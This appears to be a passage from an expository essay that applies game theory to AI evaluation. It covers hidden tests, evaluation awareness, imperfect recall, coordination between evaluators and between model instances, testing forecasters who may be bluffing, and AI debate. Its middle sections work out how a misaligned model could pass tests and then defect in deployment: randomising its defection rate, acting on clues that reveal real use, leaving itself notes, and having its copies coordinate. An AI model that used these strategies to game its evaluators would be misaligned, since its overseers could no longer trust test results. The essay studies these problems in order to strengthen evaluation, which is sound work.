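When an action can end play for good, private information on one side can be enough to leave a game without a value. Sorin, in *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on one Side (Part I)*, studied versions of the Big Match in which only one player knows the payoffs. The lower value, the upper value and the limit of the fixed-length values all exist in these games, but the lower and upper values can differ. The lower value and the limit may be transcendental functions of the players' initial beliefs, which no polynomial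 equation can describe.

### Values that never settle

In the examples so far, the fixed-length values approached a limit even when the evaluator could not guarantee it. Jean-François Mertens conjectured in 1986 that such a limit always exists in games with finitely many states, actions and signals. He also conjectured that a player who sees everything the opponent sees can guarantee the limit in long games. Ziliotto disproved both conjectures in *Zero-sum repeated games* (2013) with a game that has seven states, two actions per player and two signals.

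The players in this game take turns, see all the moves and payoffs, and receive the same signals about a state that neither sees directly. One player controls the states that pay 1 and the other controls the states that pay 0. The player in control can wait for favourable signals or try to move play to the opponent's states. An attempt can leave play stuck at the current payoff for ever, which is less likely after favourable signals. But waiting takes time, so each player has to decide how many signals to wait for.

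Ziliotto shows that, for each discount rate, this reduces to a game in which the evaluator picks any whole number and the model picks an even one. As the players become more patient, the best number of signals to wait for grows. The model can match it closely at some discount rates but not at others, so the value does not converge. In a second example, the values of the fixed-length games do not converge either.

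Each of these games has a value at every fixed length and every discount rate, and both players have memory and the same information. But an evaluator that computed the value for 1,000 days and for 10,000 could not infer the value for a million, even approximately. Gimbert and colleagues proved that games with shared signals and visible moves have a value under a suitable payoff for the whole infinite play, but that value does not determine the values of long finite games.

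Some conditions on the hidden state do restore a limit. A 2026 paper proves that a uniform value exists, and gives an algorithm to approximate it, if after enough time there is always at least some fixed positive chance that the players' beliefs about the state will return close to one of a few fixed points. Ziliotto's game violates this condition because the players can keep collecting favourable signals indefinitely. An evaluator that wants to extrapolate from short trials to long deployments would therefore need a reason to expect that old evidence about the system regularly stops being relevant.

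## Hidden tests, missing memory and separate evaluators

A mixed strategy protects the evaluator only while the model cannot see the draw. In the two-area inspection, if the model sees which area the evaluator is about to check, the evaluator's guarantee falls from −3/4 to −1, which is what it gets by always checking A.

The draw may also leak only some of the time. Suppose the model sees it with probability s and otherwise knows only the odds. An evaluator that still checks A three times in four averages −3/2 when the model sees the draw and −3/4 when it does not, so its overall average is −(3/4)(1 + s). This is −0.825 when s = 1/10. When s = 1/3 it is −1, which the evaluator could get without any secrecy, and if the draw leaks more often than that, randomising leaves the evaluator worse off.

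### Recognising a test

A hidden test is the same kind of draw. The evaluator makes test tasks look like real ones because a model that recognises the tests can behave well only during them. Kovařík and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode until the test was over. Such behaviour can also arise without anyone designing it. In another of their examples, researchers evolved digital organisms and checked during certain episodes that they were not replicating too fast. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes.

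Language models now often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

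Anthropic uses a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's system card and argues that confusing wording in the card leaves the true prevalence unclear.

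Neither rate measures how well a model can tell tests from real use, because both count only tests. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and also in 96% of real tasks, its suspicion would give no information about which one it faced. Awareness may also have no effect on behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that telling OpenAI's agents they were in an evaluation did not significantly change their performance. That is reassuring about those agents, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover a model that does use the information.

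### A model that cannot remember its tests

A model that cannot distinguish tests from real use at all is like a player with imperfect recall, who forgets what it earlier knew or did. Kovařík and colleagues start with a game in which the evaluator tests one copy of a system and, if that copy complies, puts a second copy into real use. Neither copy knows which one it is, so both must defect with the same probability, d. A misaligned system that gains only from defecting in real use succeeds with probability (1 − d) × d. This probability is highest at d = 1/2, where the first copy passes the test half the time and the second, if deployed, defects half the time.

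The coding assistant from section two plays the same game with 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses. Defecting more often causes more faults after a pass but makes a pass less likely. If the assistant gains nothing from complying, the two effects balance when it defects with probability d = 1/1001, which gives the earlier figures of a 37% chance of passing and about 10 faults afterwards.

The evaluator's confidence after a pass depends heavily on whether it allows for this trade-off. Suppose it starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned. If it assumes that a misaligned assistant defects on 1% of tasks regardless of the consequences, passing all 1,000 tests lowers the chance of misalignment to less than one in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant instead chooses its best d, the chance after the same record is still about 27%.

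More tests help here by lowering the assistant's best rate, not by catching it more often. With 2,000 tests, that rate falls to 1/2001. The assistant still passes about 37% of the time, but then causes only about five faults.

The assistant also has to randomise separately for each task. If it tossed one coin at the start to choose between always defecting and always complying, it would either fail the first test or cause no faults. The two ways of randomising are therefore not equivalent for a player that forgets. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that such a player generally needs to randomise even when it has no opponent. The assistant has no opponent in this calculation because the company's rule for accepting it is fixed.

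The full game between company and assistant is not zero-sum. In the payoffs that Kovařík and colleagues suggest, both sides get 0 if the company rejects the system. The company gains 1 if it deploys a system that complies, but a misaligned assistant does not then lose 1. The 37% is therefore a prediction about an assistant with particular aims, and no minimax theorem supports it.

### When real use reveals itself

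The calculation changes if some tasks contain a clue, such as a real customer's live database, that shows for certain whether the task is a test. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a version in which each task either contains such a clue or reveals nothing. The assistant complies when a clue shows that it is in a test, defects when a clue shows that it is in real use, and has to choose how often to defect when there is no clue. The table applies their model to 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, again for an assistant that gains nothing from complying.

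| What the assistant recognises | Chance of passing | Average faults after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 |
| 90% of tests | 37% | 100 |
| 1% of real uses | 100% | 100 |
| Every test, or every real use | 100% | 10,000 |

An assistant that recognises 90% of tests faces only about 100 that can catch it, so it defects about ten times as often on tasks that show no sign of being tests. Adding tests still works because the assistant fails to recognise a tenth of them, so doubling the number of tests halves the faults.

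If the assistant instead recognises 1% of real uses by some clue, it can comply on every task without a clue and defect only on the 100 or so real uses it recognises. It then never fails a test. In general, if a share q of real uses contain a clue and tests never do, this is the assistant's best plan once there are at least (1 − q)/q tests. For q = 1% that is 99 tests, and adding more does not change the result.

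An evaluator in this position gains more from making real use harder to recognise. If only one use in 1,000 is recognisable, the assistant still passes every time but causes about ten faults instead of 100. If only one in 10,000 is, waiting is no longer worthwhile, and the assistant's chance of passing falls to about 41%. Memory in deployment would make the problem much worse. If the assistant could leave itself a note the first time it recognised real use, being able to recognise just 1% of uses would let it defect on about 9,900 of the 10,000.

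The published awareness rates cannot be used in this table. They include cases where a model only considers whether it is in a test, which is not the same as recognising one with certainty. They also don't cover how often the model recognises real use, which the third row depends on.

### Two evaluators without a shared coin

Missing memory can also create a gap in a zero-sum game. The simplest case has two evaluators that cannot communicate. The model again hides a flaw in one of two areas. Each evaluator inspects one area, and they catch the flaw only if both inspect the area that contains it. This might be because one reads the logs, the other reads the code, and neither is conclusive alone. The payoff is 1 if they catch the flaw and 0 otherwise.

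Suppose the evaluators independently choose area A with probabilities p₁ and p₂. They catch a flaw in A with probability p₁p₂ and a flaw in B with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. If each evaluator flips a fair coin, both probabilities equal 1/4, so the lower value is 1/4.

If the model commits first, the evaluators can both inspect whichever area is more likely to contain the flaw. They succeed with probability at least 1/2, and exactly 1/2 if the model chooses the area by tossing a fair coin. The upper value is therefore 1/2 and the gap is 1/4, even though each player has only two choices and the payoff has no discontinuities. The lecture notes *Computational Game Solving* (2021) use a game with this structure, matching pennies between a team of two and one opponent,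 to show that the minimax theorem can fail for teams.

The convexity condition fails because the evaluators can both inspect A or both inspect B, but they cannot average these two strategies by inspecting A together half the time and B together half the time. If each evaluator chooses independently with even odds, they inspect different areas half the time.

A shared coin lets the evaluators randomize over their joint strategies, which raises their guaranteed chance of catching the flaw to 1/2. In practice, they could agree on a random seed before the inspection, but they would have to keep it secret. If the model obtains the seed, the evaluators catch nothing, whereas two private coins would still have caught the flaw a quarter of the time.

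The disadvantage of separate draws grows quickly. If three evaluators must all choose the right one of ten areas, a shared seed guarantees a 10% chance of success, while independent draws guarantee only 0.1%.

### Two model instances that must coordinate

Now suppose the evaluator is a single player and the model runs as two instances. The evaluator guards one of the two areas, and the instances cause harm only if both choose the unguarded one. The evaluator's payoff is 1 if there is no harm and 0 if there is.

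If the evaluator commits first, the instances can both choose the area it guards less often. Its best strategy is to guard each area half the time, so the lower value is 1/2. If the instances commit first and draw independently, the evaluator can guard the area they are more likely to choose together. By the previous calculation, they then cause harm with probability at most 1/4, so the upper value is 3/4.

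| Who has to coordinate | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators, separate coins | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two evaluators, shared secret coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two model instances, separate coins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Two model instances, shared secret coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The evaluator cannot guarantee safety with probability 3/4, even if the instances cannot communicate. A safety case might reach that figure by assuming that such instances will choose different areas half the time. But if the evaluator guards each area half the time and both instances choose A, they do harm half the time. They need no coin or message to do this, and two copies with the same weights and similar instructions may both choose A without any arrangement.

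The error grows with the number of instances. If ten instances must all choose the same unguarded area, the upper value is about 99.9%, while the lower value is still 1/2. The lower value would be the same if the instances could coordinate perfectly, because the best reply to known odds never requires randomising. An evaluator that wants a guarantee can therefore treat all the instances as one player without weakening that guarantee.

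An evaluator could rely on 3/4 if it knew the instances' odds before choosing what to guard and knew that their draws were independent. It might estimate the odds from the logs of a model with frozen weights. Independence is harder to establish, since a hidden file or a shared random seed would bring the figure back to 1/2.

### Equilibria between separate players

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the general theory of a team that faces one adversary. The team members share a payoff and may plan together beforehand, but each randomizes its moves independently. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, they choose the independent mixed strategies that maximize the team's guaranteed expected payoff. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016), which applies the idea to security, notes that such an equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases. It is also the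 best Nash equilibrium for the team.

A zero-sum game with a gap has no equilibrium between its two sides, but it can still have one among the two evaluators and the model as three separate players. When all three toss fair coins, the evaluators succeed a quarter of the time, and no player can gain by changing alone. This is not an equilibrium between the two sides because the evaluators could gain by changing together. If both always inspected A, they would catch a fair-coin model half the time.

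This matters most when the team is made up of instances of the model. In the game with two instances, the evaluator gets 3/4 at the team-maxmin equilibrium. This equilibrium is the best one for the instances, so the evaluator gets at least 3/4 in every other equilibrium between the three players. In one of them, the evaluator guards A and both instances choose A. Neither instance can do harm by switching alone, so the evaluator gets 1. Every equilibrium therefore gives the evaluator more than the 1/2 it can guarantee, and a safety case based on a Nash equilibrium with each instance as a separate player will always be too optimistic in this game.

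Iimura's *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (2024) extends the existence result to infinite games, under conditions that include compact, convex strategy sets and a payoff that is upper semicontinuous in the team's strategies. These conditions resemble those of the minimax theorems, but they guarantee an equilibrium between individuals, which can exist even when the gap is large. Finding the equilibrium may also be difficult. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals note in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* that computing an exact one is CLS-complete, so no fast method is known.

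### How large the gap can be

Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, measured the worst case when both sides are teams. Each team has k members, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so no gap can exceed 2. If each member has two choices, the largest possible gap is

2 × (1 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹).

With two choices per member, the largest gap is 0 for single players, 1 for teams of two, 1.5 for teams of three and about 1.996 for teams of ten. With more than two choices per member, the largest gap also approaches 2 as the teams grow.

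In the game that attains this gap, each team member picks 0 or 1. A unanimous team beats a divided one, and two divided teams tie. If both teams are unanimous, one wins when their choices match and the other wins when they differ. If a team of two has to commit first, its best strategy is for each member to flip a fair coin, which produces each of the four possible results a quarter of the time. The other team can reply with a fixed unanimous choice that beats three of those results and loses to the fourth, so it wins three times in four, for an average payoff of 1/2. Either team can be the one that replies, so the gap is 1.

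Schulman and Vazirani also bound how much a team can lose by drawing separately. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and k evaluators with m choices each can guarantee v with a shared coin. Their bound implies that separate coins can guarantee at least v/mᵏ⁻¹. The two-evaluator game meets this bound exactly, since a shared coin guarantees 1/2 there and separate coins guarantee 1/4.

The proof converts any coordinated plan into independent odds that keep at least 1/mᵏ⁻¹ of the probability of every combination of choices. Keeping each evaluator's overall odds does not guarantee this. Suppose a coordinated plan has both evaluators inspect A 98% of the time and both inspect B 2% of the time. If each chose independently with those odds, they would both inspect B only 0.04% of the time, a fiftieth of the original rate. If each independently inspects B 10% of the time instead, they both inspect B 1%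 of the time and both inspect A 81% of the time, so each combination in the plan keeps at least half of its original probability.

Evaluators that cannot share a seed can therefore keep part of a coordinated plan by giving more weight to the rarer choices. But the limit is weak for large teams. Five evaluators with ten choices each may keep only a ten-thousandth of the coordinated guarantee.

### One evaluator that forgets

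A single player with no memory between decisions is like a team whose members cannot communicate. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives a finite game that has no Nash equilibrium when such a player randomizes separately at each decision. This does not contradict von Neumann's theorem, which applies when players can choose a complete plan at random at the start, because a player that forgets which plan it chose cannot carry it out.

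In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a variant as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle and picks again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot goes left or right only if both choices match, and the goalkeeper tries to guess the direction. In their scoring, the shooter can guarantee only 0, but a goalkeeper that commits first cannot hold the shooter below 1. An AI monitor that starts each session without memory would face the same problem if it had to examine the same area in two sessions to confirm a flaw.

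If both players toss fair coins, the shooter can do better by always choosing left, because its two choices then always match. The goalkeeper would then always dive left, the shooter would switch again, and the cycle would never end. The forgetful shooter can change both decisions at once, which a member of a team cannot do, so the equilibrium that separate players would have is not an equilibrium here. Tewolde and colleagues show that a two-player zero-sum game with imperfect recall still has a Nash equilibrium exactly when its gap is zero. If the gap is at most ε, some pair of strategies leaves neither player more than ε to gain by changing strategy alone.

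In a weaker kind of equilibrium, a player revises one decision at a time and takes its other decisions as given. Such an equilibrium always exists if no single play reaches the same decision point twice, but it can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a monitor earns 1 if it uses a weak check in both sessions, 100 if it uses a strong check in both, and 0 if it mixes them. Using the weak check twice is an equilibrium because changing either session alone would lower the payoff to 0. Training that adjusts one session's behaviour at a time could stop at this equilibrium.

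An evaluator may be unable in practice to find out whether imperfect recall has created a gap. With perfect recall, the value of a two-player zero-sum game can be computed in time polynomial in the size of its game tree. With imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues proved that even distinguishing a gap of zero from a gap of at least ε is complete for a class of problems that researchers believe is strictly harder than NP. This holds even for games in which no player visits the same decision point twice.

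If the shooter can toss one coin at the start and follow the result both times, the game has an equilibrium again. Tewolde and colleagues set this solution aside because following the coin implies a form of memory that their players lack. An evaluator that designs its own monitors can give them that memory. In the shoot-out, one stored bit is enough, provided the opponent cannot read it.

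## Testing forecasters who may be bluffing

In most of the games so far, a minimax theorem would have helped the evaluator, because it turns a case-by-case guarantee into a uniform one. When an evaluator tests forecasts, the same step can help the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain each day, and the evaluator later compares the forecasts with the weather and passes or fails the forecaster. The evaluator wants to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities and fail anyone who is bluffing. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys a literature that began with the surprising discovery that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can often pass.

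### The calibration test

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other probability it announces. The calibration score is the gap between forecast and frequency, averaged over all days, so lower scores are better. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a bluffer can be calibrated too, if it randomises. A bluffer whose forecasts are predictable can fail badly. If it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the bluffer draws each forecast at random, the day's weather cannot depend on that day's draw.

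*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof from von Neumann's theorem. Suppose the forecaster may announce only 5%, 15%, 25%, ..., 95%. If it knew the weather strategy, it could announce each day's true probability, rounded to the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding would add at most 5 points to the score, and over 1,000 days chance would add at most another 5 on average. So for every weather strategy, some forecasting strategy has an expected score of at most 10 points.

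The game is finite, with 1,000 days, ten possible forecasts and two kinds of weather. Von Neumann's theorem therefore guarantees that a single random strategy has an expected score of at most 10 points against all weather. In general, N³ days are enough for an error of 1/N, so 8,000 days are enough for 5 points. Hart recounts that Foster and Vohra's result first appeared in 1991 and took seven years to publish, after many journal editors rejected it, saying it "cannot be true".

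Hart's proof shows only that the strategy exists, but others have found explicit procedures that a bluffer could use. For a weaker test, the bluff is simple enough to carry out by hand. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider a test that compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The bluffer announces 50% on the first day. After that, it announces 100% if its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% if they add up to more.

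The two totals then never differ by more than 1/2, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency. If each day's weather were a fair coin toss, an honest expert would announce 50% every day and typically miss the frequency by about 5 points, so the bluffer would do better on this test.

### Why a value helps the bluffer

The argument applies to many tests besides calibration. A test passes the truth if a forecaster that announces the true process passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever that process is. Given such a test, consider a game in which nature chooses a process, the forecaster chooses a forecast, and the payoff is the forecaster's chance of passing. The forecaster maximises this payoff, as the evaluator did in earlier games. The evaluator is not a player here, but its test determines the payoffs.

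If the forecaster knew nature's strategy, it could announce that strategy and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds even if nature picks its process at random, because a random draw among processes is itself a process that the forecaster can announce. If the game has a value, then for any δ > 0 the forecaster has a single random strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever nature does. A test with this weakness is called manipulable.

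An evaluator that passes every true forecaster can therefore catch bluffers only if this game has no value. Fan's theorem shows that the game often does have one. Nature's set of processes is compact and the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so the theorem applies whenever the payoff is also lower semicontinuous in nature's choice. Every test that reaches its verdict after a fixed number of days meets this condition.

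Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, use a contract to show why manipulability matters in practice. Suppose a forecaster gains 1 for supplying a forecast and loses 10 if the forecast fails the test, and an informed forecaster fails 5% of the time. The informed forecaster expects 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and accepts the contract. If the test is manipulable, a bluffer can expect almost as much even if it assumes the worst about the weather, so it accepts too. If every bluff failed 95% of the time on some sequence of weather, a bluffer that assumed the worst would expect 1 − 10 × 0.95 = −8.5 and would decline.

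### Bluffing a likelihood-ratio test

In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) gives an example in which the bluff is easy to see. The evaluator has a benchmark forecast that gives a positive probability to every possible record of n days. A forecaster announces its own probability for each record, and passes if it gave the actual record a higher probability than the benchmark did.

The bluffer picks one of the 2ⁿ possible records at random. It then announces the benchmark with that record's probability set to zero and all the others scaled up. Suppose n is 10 and the benchmark treats each day as a fair coin toss, so each record has probability 1/1,024. The bluffer raises the probability of each of the other 1,023 records to 1/1,023. It fails only if the chosen record occurs, so it passes with probability 1,023/1,024 whatever the weather. For any n, it passes with probability at least 1 −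 2⁻ⁿ.

This test can fail a forecaster that reports the true probabilities. If the weather really is ten fair coin tosses, such a forecaster gives every record exactly the same probability as the benchmark and always fails, while the bluffer nearly always passes. The evaluator could instead fail a forecaster only if the benchmark gave the actual record at least 20 times the forecaster's probability. Any forecaster that reports the true probabilities would then pass at least 95% of the time, but the same bluff would still work.

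### How far the result reaches

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a bluffer can pass any test that passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, reaches a verdict by a fixed date, and uses no forecasts other than those announced along the way. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests that may fail a forecaster on any day but have no deadline for passing one.

*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) then extended the result to every Borel test of day-by-day forecasts, including tests whose verdict depends on the entire infinite record. A Borel test is one whose verdict can be built from events settled in finite time by combining them with "and", "or" and "not", at most countably many at a time. Long-run calibration is a Borel test, and so is practically any other rule that someone could write down.

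Fan's theorem may not apply to these tests, because the payoff can be discontinuous. Shmaya used Donald Martin's 1998 theorem on Blackwell games. In each round of a Blackwell game, both players choose an action at the same time and then see what the other chose. The game continues forever, and the payoff can be any bounded Borel function of the whole play. Martin proved that such a game has a value if one player has finitely many actions per round and the other has at most countably many.

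Two of the earlier games without a value violate these conditions. In the larger number game, both players have infinitely many choices in a single round, and in the unobserved Big Match the evaluator does not see what the model did.

In Shmaya's game, nature chooses rain or no rain each day, and the forecaster announces a rational probability of rain, so it has countably many actions. If the forecaster knows nature's strategy, it can announce each day's probability with a rounding error that halves from day to day. It can make the total effect of these errors as small as it likes, so it passes the test with probability close to 1 − ε. Martin's theorem then gives a single strategy that works against all weather, including weather that reacts to past forecasts.

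Drawing the test at random and keeping the draw secret does not help the evaluator if the forecaster knows each test's chance of being drawn. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) show that if every possible test uses only the announced forecasts and passes the truth with certainty, a bluffer who knows these chances can still pass with probability close to 1 on every sequence. A bluffer who does not know them has no strategy that passes every such test at once. But Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001) shows that one forecaster can pass any countable collection of calibration tests at once, such as all those that a computer program could carry out.

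### Escapes that need unlimited data

An evaluator can avoid these results by asking the forecaster for a complete theory at the start instead of a forecast each day. The theory must give a probability of rain for every day after every possible history. The evaluator can then use forecasts for situations that never arise, such as the forecast for Wednesday if Tuesday was rainy, even though Tuesday turned out dry.

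In *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) constructed a test of complete theories that no random strategy can manipulate. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed such a test without that assumption.

Their test starts from a fixed list of infinite sequences that includes a continuation of every finite history. One such list is all the sequences with only finitely many rainy days. Around each listed sequence, the evaluator draws a window containing all the sequences that match it for some number of days from the start. For each theory, the evaluator makes this number large enough that the theory gives the windows together, excluding the listed sequences themselves, a very small probability. A theory fails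 if the weather doesn't exactly follow any listed sequence but still lands in the theory's windows, however small the evaluator makes them.

A true theory almost never fails, because it assigns its own windows almost no probability. If a bluffer draws its theory at random, a small enough window around each listed sequence lies inside the windows of nearly all the theories it might draw. So whatever odds the bluffer uses, some weather defeats it. The game has no value because the payoff is not lower semicontinuous in nature's choice. A tiny change in the process can move the weather into a window and turn a pass into a failure.

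The test is of little use to an evaluator with a deadline. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that under any test that passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, a bluffer can pick any number of days in advance and almost certainly avoid failing for that long. It is exposed only if the evaluator collects more days of data than that. The two are therefore playing the larger number game, and a bluffer that knows the deadline can win by picking a number of days beyond it.

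A bluffer may go undetected even with unlimited data. The same paper shows that for any process fixed in advance, a bluffer has a strategy that passes with probability close to 1 when the weather follows that process. The set of weather sequences on which a bluffer fails is topologically large, but it may have very low probability. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that their test is likely to catch a bluffer, and they do not recommend using it.

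Shmaya found two other ways to avoid this problem, but neither is practical. One is a non-Borel test of daily forecasts. It uses an uncountable set of sequences with the property that any process giving the set positive probability also gives positive probability to some single sequence in it. A forecaster fails if the weather follows a sequence that is in the set and that the forecasts gave probability zero. The axiom of choice implies that such a set exists but does not provide a way to tell which sequences belong to it, so no evaluator could apply the test.

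The other way around this problem is for the evaluator to ask each day for the probability of an event that no finite record can settle, such as whether it will rain infinitely often. A forecaster passes if its answers converge to the truth. For every randomized strategy, there is some sequence of weather on which the strategy fails with probability at least one half, but the evaluator never finds out whether the forecaster has failed.

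### Bluffs that are too hard to compute

The minimax argument proves that a successful bluff exists, but not that a forecaster can compute it. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a fast test that exploits this gap. The evaluator reads the data, a string of 0s and 1s, as a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and it gave them a probability below ε after seeing the number. A forecaster that knows the true process fails with probability less than ε, because it fails only when an outcome whose true probability was below ε occurs.

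To pass whenever a number is followed by its correct factors, a bluffer must give those factors a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor the number by drawing from the bluffer's forecasts about 1/ε times and checking each result. No fast method for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer is publicly known. Fortnow and Vohra also construct a test that a bluffer could pass only by solving problems as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

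These tests work only on data that might contain the answers to hard problems. Weather records, for example, don't contain prime factors, so every bluffer would pass a test that used them. Fortnow and Vohra also prove more generally that for any limit on a forecaster's running time, there is a somewhat slower test that every forecaster within the limit eventually fails on some sequence. The calibration test gives no such protection, because a bluffer can pass it with a simple procedure.

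### Restricting what a forecaster may announce

An evaluator with finite data can catch bluffers if it can justify ruling out some processes in advance. Suppose that on each of 20 days the true probability of rain is either 10% or 90%, and the forecaster must announce one of the two. The evaluator's benchmark treats every combination of these daily probabilities as equally likely, so it gives rain a 50% probability each day. The forecaster passes if its forecasts gave the actual record a higher probability than the benchmark did, which requires the outcome it called likely to occur on at least 15 days.

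A forecaster that knows the true probabilities passes 98.9% of the time. A bluffer that picks 10% or 90% by coin toss passes only 2.1% of the time. No bluffing strategy can guarantee more, because if nature also sets each day's probability by coin toss, the weather is equivalent to 20 fair coin tosses, and a bluffer has at most a 2.1% chance of predicting 15 or more correctly.

This game has a minimax value, 2.1%, so the evaluator does not rely on the value being missing. The forecaster's usual argument fails before the existence of a value matters. Nature can mix the allowed processes to produce fair coin tosses, and the forecaster has no good reply because it is not allowed to announce 50%.

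Pomatto proved that this pattern holds generally. A class of processes is testable if and only if some weighted average of them can be distinguished almost perfectly from every process in the class, given enough data. The evaluator can then use that average as the benchmark in a likelihood-ratio test. Pomatto also showed that, for a given amount of data and a given chance of passing a true forecaster, some test of this kind minimizes the chance of passing that a bluffer can guarantee.

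Markov processes, in which tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's weather, form a testable class. A class that contains only small departures from one baseline process is not testable, because any average of them is also close to the baseline. A class with only one process is too narrow to test, because a bluffer knows that process as well as any expert does.

Requiring forecasts to differ sharply from the benchmark would also stop the bluff in the ten-day example. The bluffer makes a forecast by removing one record from the benchmark, which changes the probability of any event by at most 1/1,024, so the requirement would rule that forecast out.

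When the class of possible processes is convex and compact, bluffers can still manipulate tests that must end by a fixed deadline. One such class is the exchangeable processes, in which a record's probability doesn't depend on the order of its rainy and dry days. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a test of daily forecasts that bluffers cannot manipulate when the process is exchangeable, but the test needs unlimited data.

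The evaluator also has to be right about the class. In the 20-day example, a forecaster that knows the chance of rain is 50% on some day cannot say so, and a wrong restriction could exclude every informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni also object, in their paper on future-independent tests, that an evaluator who knows the process has a few fixed parameters can estimate them from the data and may not need a forecaster. This doesn't apply to the 20-day example, because past weather may not show which of the two probabilities comes next.

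*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) gives the evaluator a prior over the possible processes instead of restricting them. Under general conditions, a likelihood test against the prior's predictions separates informed forecasters from bluffers with high probability, as judged by that prior. The test rejects some informed forecasters, but only on processes that the evaluator would quickly learn from the data anyway. The guarantee may not hold if the true process is one that was very unlikely under the prior.

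### Comparing two forecasters

An evaluator that cannot justify a restriction may be able to use a second forecaster. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes cross-calibration, which groups days by the pair of forecasts made. On the days when one forecaster announces 40% and the other 30%, the frequency of rain cannot match both. If there are 400 such days and one forecaster is right, the frequency will be closer to the other's forecast only about 2% of the time.

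A forecaster that knows the true process passes the test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. If such a forecaster is present, a bluffer passes only by agreeing closely with it on all but finitely many days. Feinberg and Stewart proved that each bluffing strategy can achieve this only for a topologically small set of true processes. The test uses ordinary daily forecasts and needs no restriction on the weather. It also gives useful results in finite time, although there may be no fixed limit on how long it takes.

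A test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein selects whichever of two forecasters gave the actual record the higher probability. To be likely to win, a bluffer can be far from the truth on at most a fixed number of days. But the test always selects someone, so if both forecasters are bluffing, it selects a bluffer.

Cross-calibration can still catch bluffers when no informed forecaster is present. Under a stricter version, two bluffers that randomise separately can both pass only on a topologically small set of weather sequences, although this version may also fail some informed forecasters. If the bluffers share their random draws, however, they can announce the same forecast every day. This reduces the comparison to an ordinary calibration test, which both can pass. An evaluator who relies on cross-calibration therefore needs evidence that at least one forecaster is informed or that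 the forecasters cannot coordinate.

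## AI debate and the order of play

An evaluator that cannot judge one forecaster alone may learn more by comparing two, and AI debate applies a similar idea to questions of any kind. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. In this game, the two debaters are the players, and the evaluator is the judge, whose verdict sets their payoffs.

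"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument until neither debater can change the judge's mind, rather than seeing every argument for each place.

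The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that self-play can find approximate equilibria and that training is stable near them. These hopes about training need separate evidence, because the first hope is only about how debaters behave in equilibrium.

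### A value without a minimax theorem

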